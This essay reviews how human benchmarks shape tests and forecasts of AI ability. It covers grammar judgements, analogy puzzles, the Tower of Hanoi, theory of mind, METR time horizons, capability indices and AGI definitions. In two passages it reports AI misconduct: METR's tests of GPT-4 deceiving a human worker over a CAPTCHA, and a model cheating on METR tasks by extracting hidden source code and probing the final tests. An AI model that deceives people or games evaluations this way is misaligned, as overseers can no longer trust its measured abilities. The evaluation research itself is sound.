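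The examples more plausibly showed the models what the task was than taught them the skill on the spot, because a few examples seem far too little to teach a rule of grammar to a system that has no trace of it. Even if the examples did teach the skill, the training given to people may have done the same, and nobody concludes from that training that people had no grasp of English grammar beforehand. So the original comparison probably underestimated the models. But Lampinen's result doesn't show that models are better than people at deep nesting, because people weren't given the hardest sentences.

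### Judging grammar and knowing grammar

Dentella and colleagues asked people and models the same question: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, from eight areas of grammar, such as the order of adjectives. Three OpenAI models (two versions of GPT-3 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT) each judged every sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, where people did far better. People also changed their answers less and became more accurate with repetition.

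The models said yes to about three quarters of the sentences. The most agreeable of them, text-davinci-003, said yes 89.1% of the time and was right 55.6% of the time. Since half the sentences were grammatical, we can work out how often it accepted each kind:

share of yes answers = (grammatical accepted + ungrammatical accepted)/2 = 0.891

accuracy = (grammatical accepted + 1 - ungrammatical accepted)/2 = 0.556

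The model accepted 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones. It may have barely been able to tell them apart, or it may have told them apart quite well but had a strong habit of saying yes. The accuracy score doesn't show which explanation is right.

Researchers can test a model's grasp of grammar without asking it for a yes or no answer by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) used a test of this kind to reply to earlier yes-or-no tests, and according to Millière and Rathkopf, the models' preferences then matched human judgements. They concluded that the apparent failures came from how the models were asked.

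Dentella and colleagues had anticipated part of this. People were asked the same question and could answer it. And if someone treats a model's fluent writing as evidence that it has a human grasp of grammar, they argue, its strange judgements should count as evidence against. That seems fair, and the models also gave different answers to the same sentence. But this instability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models ran on default settings, and a chatbot normally picks its words partly by chance. A model with a steady 87% chance of saying yes would switch answers between tries about 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13), which is within the 18% to 26% range that Dentella and colleagues reported.

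Both teams can be right about what they measured. The models could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and were bad at reporting the difference. A linguist who wants to know whether a system can learn grammar from text alone should care more about the probabilities. A student who asked one of those models to check her essay needed it to report mistakes, and it would have served her badly. (All three models are long obsolete.)

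### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Letter-string puzzles test whether someone can spot a pattern and apply it to new letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, the last letter has moved two places along, so MNO becomes MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problems, including these puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet. Suppose the alphabet runs x, l, d, q, m, c, and "x l d" becomes "x l m". The last letter again moved two places, from d past q to m, so "l d q" should become "l d c". Somebody who understood the original puzzle should be able to solve this one with the new alphabet in view. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

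Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do unreliably unless they can use a tool such as code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop, and the earlier results on counting letters in words also make it plausible. The explanation can be tested by letting a model run code. If counting is the only obstacle, the model should do about as well with a scrambled alphabet as with the usual one.

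Success with code wouldn't convince everyone. With the ordinary alphabet, a model may know from its training text that Q comes two places after O, without having to work out anything about order. Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet to remove that help. In their defense, one could say that working with an unfamiliar order is a large part of reasoning by analogy in general. Whether counting is auxiliary depends on how much we include in "analogical reasoning", and we can't settle that from the test results.

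### A puzzle with 32,767 moves

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on large enough versions of this and similar puzzles. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions exceeded their output limits.

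To move n discs, the player moves the n - 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n - 1 moves. The table assumes that each move takes ten tokens to write down. It also uses the formula for a hundred steps in a row, p^n, where n is now the number of moves, to show how often a solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish without a mistake.

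| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

Suppose a model solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle can write at most 64,000 tokens. It can list the moves for 12 discs but not for 13, which would take about 82,000 tokens. Fifteen discs would take five times its limit, so we can't learn anything about its reasoning from a failure there. But the limit can't explain a failure at ten discs, where the full list would take less than a sixth of the space. A model that fails at ten discs may have made a rare slip somewhere in a thousand moves, or it may have lost track of the method entirely. To find out which, someone would have to check where the first mistake occurs, not just whether the final answer is right.

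A person who made one move a second would need over nine hours to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and we wouldn't question her reasoning if she gave up. She could show that she understands the puzzle by explaining the method, and a model could do so by writing a short program that prints the moves. But writing the program would be a poor test of whether the model can carry out a long procedure carefully, which matters a great deal if it will work unsupervised. Asking for the full list of moves is a reasonable way to test that, as long as the list fits within the model's output limit.

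### Right answers by an unfamiliar route

A model's failures can mislead us, but people can also dismiss its successes because it didn't achieve them as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call this kind of dismissal "mechanistic chauvinism". Suppose a network learns a way of adding that works for any numbers but isn't the one children learn at school. Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny that it can add, because its method is general. They agree that a huge table of memorised sums wouldn't qualify.

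Behaviour alone can sometimes show whether a system is looking up memorised answers or using a method. A table of sums for every pair of numbers below 100 needs only 10,000 entries, so a network could have memorised it. A table for numbers of up to 100 digits would need about 10^200 entries, which is impossible to store. A system that gets random sums of that length right must be using some method, even if nobody knows what it is.

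Millière and Rathkopf use language as a real-life example. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that language models lack genuine grammar, however well they write, because they are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. Millière and Rathkopf point to growing evidence from the models' internal workings that they represent the nested structure of sentences. They argue that if a critic defines grammatical competence as having the mechanism that linguists attribute to people, models fail by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

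This is a good reply to anyone who says that models can't really handle grammar, but it works less well against someone who wants to know how people do it. Dentella and colleagues, for example, asked whether language models can serve as theories of human language. If models handle grammar by a different mechanism than people do, that is a good reason to say no, just as a plane is a poor theory of how birds fly.

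Millière and Rathkopf also consider a more basic objection, that we have nothing but humans to measure the models against. Humans are the only beings that we all agree think with language, and the models learn from text that humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to start with human abilities, but want us to use them as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds". For example, researchers can use a description of human memory to decide what to look for first in a machine, without requiring the machine to match it. As they learn how models work, they can revise the description, and they may end up with a set of abilities that suits machines better than the human one. Millière and Rathkopf rule out only definitions that settle the matter in advance, for instance by requiring a biological brain.

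This seems right, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Their test for real competence is generality, so somebody has to decide which tasks a method must cover to count as general. The dispute about the scrambled alphabet shows how hard it can be to agree on that.

### Where will Maxi look for the chocolate?

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, show how a model can score too high. The best-known one is a story about a boy called Maxi. He and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is out she moves it to the green one. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in the original 1983 study, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

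In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests like this one without being trained for them, and suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Critics pointed out that these stories and their answers are all over the internet. Language models are trained on a lot of the psychology literature, which a four-year-old taking the test hasn't read.

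The more easily a model could pass a test without the ability being tested, the weaker a pass is as evidence of that ability. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have theory of mind or lack it, and that a model with the ability passes 90% of the time. If the test story is new, a model without the ability might pass only 10% of the time, so a pass should leave us 90% sure that the model has it (0.9/(0.9 + 0.1)). If the story was in the training text, a model without the ability might pass 80% of the time, so a pass should leave us only 53% sure (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)), barely above the 50% we started with.

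Tomer Ullman and others tried to separate memory from ability by making small changes to the stories. If the cupboards have transparent doors, Maxi can see the chocolate and will look in the green one. Changes like this sharply reduced the models' scores. That is strong evidence that the earlier passes depended on the familiar wording, but it doesn't prove that the models had no theory of mind. A model might follow what Maxi sees and still give the usual answer because the usual story is so common, which would be the kind of interference Nanda and colleagues found. A pass on an altered story is therefore more informative than a failure.

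Newer tests avoid the problem by using new material. ToMBench has 2,860 questions written from scratch in English and Chinese. ExploreToM searches for stories that are difficult to follow, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance on them. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, these scores don't measure how often such models misread people in general. Further training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from a better grasp of other minds and how much from practice with this sort of story.

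Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the leading models now perform about as well as people on several tests, citing Strachan and colleagues (2024) among others, but that harder tests don't support the early claims that theory of mind emerged spontaneously. They attribute the apparent successes mostly to leaked answers and to models' reliance on a familiar format.

The tests also rely on the assumption that someone who can predict what another person will do can act on the prediction, which is so obvious in people that the tests don't check it. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a repeated game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People usually learn to take turns. GPT-4 could predict the turn-taking when asked, but kept choosing its own favourite every time. It coordinated significantly better when it was made to predict the other player's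 move before choosing its own. A test made of questions would have shown that GPT-4 had the necessary knowledge, but anyone who relied on that test to predict how it would play would have been wrong.

An examiner who gives a model as much time to reason as possible, to be fair to it, may lower its score. In a study by Gong and colleagues (2026) that van Duijn and colleagues describe, models tended to become less accurate on theory-of-mind questions as their reasoning got longer, and making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason more made them do worse. Nobody yet knows why.

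### When the logical answer counts as a mistake

More recent models raise the same difficulties. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The model tests ran in October and November 2025, so they included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no models released since.

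The questions were about sentences with "if". Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and Paul hasn't mowed it. Asked whether he got the money, based on what Mary says, most of us would say no, because we take her to mean *only* if he mows the lawn. In strict logic we can't tell, since she might also pay him for cooking dinner. But when Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", we tend to assume the pizza is there whether he is hungry or not. The researchers counted "no" as correct for the first kind of sentence and "yes" for the second.

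People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, but only 57% for those like the one about the pizza. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stuck closely to strict logic, which was scored as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11% on the lawn type and 3% on the pizza type, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Eight other models read every "if" as "only if". As a result, Llama 3.3 scored 97% on the lawn type, higher than the average person, and 17% on the pizza type.

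An older open model scored far higher than GPT-5 in this study, and models built for reasoning did no better than the rest, so a low score doesn't indicate poor reasoning in general. A high score on the lawn sentences doesn't show that a model understood what Mary meant either, because a rigid rule is enough to get them right. Morosi and colleagues conclude that even the best scorers were following a fixed rule instead of adapting to the context as people do.

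They asked whether models reason like people, and for that question it makes sense to score the models against people's answers. But the scores would be a misleading measure of how well the models reason. A lawyer who asks whether a contract rules out a payment may well want the strict answer, and the prompts didn't specify which reading to use. It would be worth repeating the test with an instruction to read Mary's remarks as everyday conversation. If the models that gave strict answers then gave the human ones, we would know that they had understood the sentences and had only misjudged which reading was wanted.

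### What it costs to ignore behaviour

Memorised answers and misleading failures can make tests of behaviour seem untrustworthy, and some researchers come close to rejecting such tests altogether. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very clever octopus that intercepts messages between two people and learns to imitate one of them, without knowing anything about the things they mention. They argue that a system's fluent answers are no evidence of understanding unless its words are connected to the world in some way. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a similar argument, but he thinks the missing feature is the right kind of internal symbols.

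Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, turns this into an explicit rule and shows that it has a strange consequence. According to the rule, passing a test shouldn't make us more confident that a system has an ability, unless we also know whether it has the important feature, such as a connection between words and world. Once we do know, a pass should count in its favour. Suppose we follow the rule and hold these views about how likely a system is to have the ability:

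| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 90% | 40% |
| Fails the test | 70% | 20% |

Suppose also that we start out 50% confident that the system has the ability. The rule requires us to stay at 50% whether it passes or fails, as long as we don't know about the feature. Let a be the chance that a system has the feature if it passes, and b the chance if it fails:

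0.9a + 0.4(1 - a) = 0.5, so a = 0.2

0.7b + 0.2(1 - b) = 0.5, so b = 0.6

We would have to believe that a system that fails is three times as likely to have the feature as one that passes. Rushing proves that some version of this always follows from the rule. In his example, a bin's failure to answer our questions would have to make us think it more likely to have the feature. The people who defend the rule surely believe the reverse, since they think the feature helps produce intelligent behaviour.

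A milder rule would let a pass count for a little. That doesn't help much in the example. If a pass takes us to 52%, a rises only to 0.24, which is still far below 0.6. Rushing shows that the difference between our confidence after a pass and after a failure equals the boost from a pass divided by the chance of failing:

confidence after a pass - confidence after a failure = boost from a pass/chance of failing

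If a pass raises our confidence by one percentage point and the system had a 50% chance of failing, our confidence after a pass is only two points higher than it would be after a fail. For that difference to be 20 points, the chance of failing must be 5%. So if a pass counts for very little, the test can be informative only if we already expected the system to pass. Rushing thinks this is absurd too, because it would mean that sophisticated behaviour is commonplace.

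This argument may be too hasty, because sophisticated behaviour is rare in nature but common among chatbots. Someone who expects any current model to write a decent poem can reasonably learn very little from seeing one do it, and quite a lot from seeing one fail. The argument also gives no reason for doubt to a sceptic who is already certain that language models lack something essential to understanding. He can ignore every test without contradicting himself, but his position has a serious drawback, since no behaviour could change his mind.

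Ignoring a model's behaviour is riskier when the ability being tested is dangerous. Rushing is mainly concerned with tests like those METR ran on GPT-4 to see whether it could copy itself, acquire resources or deceive people. If a pass on such a test isn't treated as evidence until we have a theory of machine cognition, a developer could release a dangerous model because nobody has the theory yet.

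Rushing instead proposes asking how likely the behaviour would be under each explanation we take seriously, and changing our minds about the explanations if the behaviour surprises us. In the calculation about Maxi's chocolate, for example, we discount a pass on a famous story because memory could easily produce it, not because a machine did it. The same approach works for one of METR's results, in which GPT-4 appeared to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Melanie Mitchell objected that GPT-4 had needed a lot of prompting. If she is right, the result is weak evidence that the model could deceive someone on its own, and running the test again without the help would give better evidence.

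## How do human yardsticks enter forecasts of AI?

Forecasters mostly use human yardsticks in four ways. They measure tasks by how long people need for them, put AI models on a single scale of ability as psychologists do with people, score models against a list of human mental abilities, or estimate how much computation a brain does and ask when machines will match it. Using any of these can bring an assumption based on humans into a forecast, even if the forecaster has no intuitions about AI.

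Human working time can be a harmless unit in forecasts of AI, just as horsepower is for cars. Engineers who use horsepower don't assume that the same hills are hard for cars and horses. A forecaster makes a much stronger claim by also assuming that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. A badly chosen unit puts every measurement off by about the same factor, but if the assumed order of difficulty is wrong, the measurements may not belong on one scale at all.

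### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in software and research. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, and others took eight hours or more. People with relevant skills attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. AI agents then made about eight attempts at each one. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the researchers estimate it by fitting a curve:

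P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Psychologists normally estimate an item's difficulty from test-takers' results. Kwa and colleagues instead set it in advance from human times, so the human order of difficulty is part of the formula.

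On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For the curve to give 80% at 27 minutes, (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, so

β = ln(4)/ln(289/27) = 0.585

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, which gives

P(success) = 1/(1 + (480/289)^0.585) = 0.43

The model should complete about 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours and 80% of those that take 27 minutes. Its expected success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon does not separate tasks it does reliably from tasks it cannot do.

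The horizon is also very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated it at 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With β unchanged, the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task would be 30% at the lower end of that interval and 63% at the upper end.

### From horizons to dates

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They estimated that if this trend continued, AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours of human work) around the middle of 2029, at least on software tasks like theirs.

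If all the human times were ten times too long, every horizon would shrink to a tenth of its reported value. But a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, so at 207 days per doubling the forecast date would move back by less than two years. METR reported that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, a doubling every three and a half months. At that faster pace, the delay would be about a year.

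An error in the doubling time changes the forecast far more than an error in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, it reaches one month after about 4.8 years. A starting horizon half as long would add 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

A poor choice of human unit therefore causes limited error in a forecast, but a wrong assumption about how difficulty grows with human time can cause much more because it can change the doubling time.

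### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

The METR tasks that take people longer are mostly harder for AI models too. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates averaged over all the models, a close fit for a measure that uses no information about AI.

The wide range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours, contributes to this close fit, though. Kwa and colleagues wrote the tasks under a minute specially, and they report a jump in success rates between these and the longer tasks. The first version of GPT-4 succeeded in 98% of attempts at the very short tasks and 23% of attempts at the main set of longer ones. Part of the close fit may come from this difference between the two collections. As with school mathematics and 100-digit sums, a trend across an enormous range can hide a weak trend within narrower parts of it.

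Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on its later set of 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the systems' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that systems usually did about as well on 30-minute tasks as on two-minute ones.

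Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Here, a human assumption demonstrably distorted the measurements. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did, mainly for GPT-4-era systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

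The effect on METR's overall trend seems to be small. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of each system's ability to fit METR's chart, without converting them into human time, and the results were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons may therefore track growing ability well even where their values in minutes are inaccurate.

Forecasts depend on longer tasks, however, and METR's set has none over 30 hours. Suppose an AI's ability grows steadily, at a pace that has doubled its horizon every four months. Getting from 30 hours to 167 takes about 2.5 doublings, or ten months. If difficulty rose only half as fast with human time over that stretch, it would take five months, and if it rose twice as fast, 20 months. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the straight line to continue. METR has warned that a well-known forecast, the AI Futures timelines model,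 is highly sensitive to a related assumption about how much harder or easier each further doubling of the horizon becomes. Changing that one parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The forecast therefore depends heavily on tasks that nobody has measured, though this doesn't show that it is biased.

### Where human time stops working

Human time can't explain everything about AI's progress, as Ord pointed out, because some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI while others take people extremely long and AI very little time. Epoch AI gives an example of each. People needed about 112 seconds for a typical task in a test of simple computer use and got 73% right, when the best AI systems got a little over 40%. The same generation of systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. (The scores are now out of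 date.)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Time horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, mathematics and science questions, but grew at a similar rate. A forecaster who used the software horizon for office work in general would be making the same inference as someone who trusts a chatbot with patients because it scored well on exams.

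In other cases, METR doubted that a horizon was meaningful. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If its accuracy kept declining that slowly, its horizon would be over 1,000 minutes of video. But a person can skip through a video, and a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. The price clients paid for freelance programming jobs didn't predict o1's success on them, which surprised METR because price should roughly reflect hours of work.

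Video length and price are only substitutes for human time, so these failures are weaker evidence against human time itself. METR did have human times for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but those times stopped predicting success once the best models got most of the questions right. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found only a weak relation between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

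Under its 2025 rule, METR left out a benchmark when the relation between tasks' difficulty for humans and models' success was too weak for most of the models. This sensibly protects the measure, but it also means that the published trends come from fields where the human order of difficulty holds reasonably well for models.

### Whose time counts?

People differ a great deal in how long they take to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of their code repositories to the people who maintained it and skilled contractors who had never seen it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

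This would be only a matter of units if contractors always took, say, ten times as long. But the ratio varied, so the two groups would put the tasks in a different order. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. It was among the quickest for maintainers, at under five minutes, while a contractor spent over an hour and a half on it. The AI agents failed it in about 30 attempts. Their results on these problems fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', which makes sense because the agents were also new to the code. (There were only a handful of problems, and the agents date from 2024.)

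METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an employee who has known the project for years does in a day. A forecast of when AI will replace such employees also needs an assumption about how quickly AI could learn what they know.

The times are also noisy. In March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest times in noisy data are likely to be overestimates, so correcting for noise would probably shorten the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried a correction that reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though it warned against relying on these numbers.

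### Doing better and scoring lower

METR also ran a simulation to show how mistakes on tasks that are easy for humans can affect the estimate of a model's 50% horizon. It altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

A few failures on very short tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so the failures make it a poor fit. The fitted curve is then shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect from a more reliable model.

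When people see an AI fail at something easy, they tend to lower their opinion of it too much. In METR's measurements, the same kind of failure raised the estimate of a model's time horizon. Both errors come from assuming that anyone who can do long, hard tasks will almost never fail short, easy ones. METR found a large effect only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks available, but newer models' horizons are closer still.

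### Three horizons for one model

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

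| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | not reported |

The estimates differ so much because there are few long tasks, and a small change in the results on those tasks can push the 50% point far beyond their length. In a made-up example using the β from Claude Opus 4.5, a model that succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that succeeds on 84% has a horizon of about 270 hours, although nobody has given it a task anywhere near that long. Leaving out the cheating didn't help much, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

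We can't tell from any of these ways of handling cheating whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure means assuming it couldn't, and counting it as success means treating finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. METR also screened out human attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, but that did less harm, because METR needed only some honest successes to time a task. To measure a model's ability, METR needs to know how every attempt would have gone without cheating.

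METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Since May 2026 it has also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Forecasts that extend the trend from the newest models therefore start from the least certain points.

### One scale for every model

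The Epoch Capabilities Index compares AI models without using the time humans take on tasks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses models' scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Under the one-parameter formula, for example, if model A gets 50% on a benchmark and model B gets 88%, B's ability is two points higher than A's. If B then gets 50% on a harder benchmark that A never took, and model C gets 88%, C is two points above B and four above A. This comparison of A and C is valid only if both benchmarks measure the same ability.

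The index does not depend on what humans find difficult, because a benchmark counts as hard only when AI models do badly on it. It also has no human unit, which is why, as Nguyen and Fithian note, it is harder to interpret than a time horizon. Like much of psychological testing, it relies on the assumption that one number can sum up a test-taker's ability.

There is good evidence that a single number can summarize much of what a model can do. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, so models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, even though their method uses no information about dates or computing power. Forecasters can extend that line, or watch for a bend that might show AI had begun to speed up its own development.

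But a general factor in AI models may not mean what it means in people. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size and reading ability are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be better than older ones at most things, because developers have more computing power and work on many abilities at once. That alone would produce a strong general factor, even if coding and poetry were unrelated inside a model. If a developer then stopped working on poetry, coding could improve while poetry did not. To find out whether the abilities are connected, researchers would have to compare models of similar age and size, or train a model on one ability and see whether the other improves.

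Fields also differ too much to be summarized in one number. In METR's comparison of benchmarks, the horizon doubled about every three months for competition mathematics and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Even within software, Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for a particular AI to do consistently better or worse on a particular task than its ability and the task's difficulty would predict.

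The index is fairly reliable for predicting scores on similar benchmarks. Using it to predict when AI will do some untested kind of work assumes that the general factor extends to that work. It is reasonable to object that it may not, but that objection isn't evidence that the index has already misled forecasters.

Some researchers also want a human unit, but without paying people to attempt every new benchmark. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from the performance of AI models. This could save a lot of work, but it relies on a stable relation between human time and difficulty for AI. That relation isn't a straight line in METR's data, and it is weak in some other fields. The predicted times also can't serve as independent evidence that long tasks are harder for AI.

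### A list of abilities made for people

*A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into which test scores are correlated. The theory is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

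The definition gives an AI system up to ten points for each of ten abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, which came out 29 months later, scored 57%. If scores kept rising at that pace, AI would gain the remaining 43 points in about three and a half years and reach 100% early in 2029.

Extending the line for the total score assumes that each point is about as hard to gain as the last. Yet both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so extending the line for that ability alone would give no date. The total rose because of gains in other abilities. A breakthrough in memory could also close the gap much earlier than the projected date.

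The list has some basis as a guide to what AI might lack. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observed that the broad abilities in the theory roughly correspond to fields of AI research, such as reasoning, learning and perception. But psychologists grouped the abilities as they did because people who do well on one test in a group tend to do well on the others. Researchers would have to find the same pattern in AI systems before they could assume that a few memory tests show how good a system's memory is in general.

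*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection in an audit of definitions of AGI. It leaves open whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people, and points out that evidence from people can't settle the question. It also separates the theory, which nobody designed for AI, from the later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

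The effect of those choices is easy to see in the published scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to letting strong abilities make up for weak ones, and compares results under different values of an exponent p. The usual formula for an average of this kind is

score = (average of each ability score^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, so GPT-5 scores 57% and GPT-4 scores 27%. When p is 0.5, they score about 49% and 15%. As p approaches zero, both scores fall to zero, because each model scores zero on at least one ability. A forecaster could therefore start from 57%, 49% or 0% for GPT-5 using the same test results.

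*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* bases its case partly on people, for whom an extreme weakness in one area usually causes serious problems in daily life. This is certainly true of someone who can't form new memories. But an AI system without lasting memory can still contribute to a long project, as Claude did when it translated most of a large program with the help of notes that other copies had written. How much a weakness should count depends on the system's task and the aids it has, so we can't determine it from the human pattern.

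The list clearly carries human categories into the score. It is less clear whether this has made anyone's forecast too early or too late. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that people's tendency to see human qualities in machines and to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs encourages inflated claims about AGI. One of their examples is a study that recovered the locations of places from a language model's internal activity, which some people took as a sign that the model understood the world. Altmeyer and colleagues recovered rough locations from an untrained network whose inputs included noisy coordinates. Their experiment shows that such a result is weak evidence of understanding, but it didn't measure anyone's forecasts.

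### The brain as an amount of computation

Hans Moravec, known for the paradox about easy and hard tasks, also forecast AI from the computing power of the brain. He estimated how much computing would match the retina's work, scaled this up to the whole brain, and asked when computers would be that powerful. This method assumes that the brain's computation is a useful guide to how much a machine will need, but not that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI.

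Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" developed the idea much further. It drew on work by Joseph Carlsmith, who had estimated the computing power needed to match a brain. A brain-sized AI also has to be trained, and this can take far more computation than running it. As Kwa and colleagues describe the framework, it relates training computation to the "effective horizon length" of tasks, roughly how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether what it did worked. In simplified form:

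training computation = computation per second × seconds per example × number of examples

If each example takes an hour instead of a second, the total is 3,600 times as large, or almost 12 doublings. So human-like assumptions about task length can matter here too, even though the calculation starts with the brain. Cotra also considered anchors such as the computation a brain does while a person grows up and the computation involved in evolution.

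Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs tells us little about the amount the other needs. Similarly, the food a horse eats is a poor guide to how much petrol a car will use. Depending on the method, a machine might match human ability with far less computing power than a brain, or fall short even with far more. Cotra's estimate depends less on any one comparison because she uses several anchors, but this doesn't answer the objection if all of them are poor guides.

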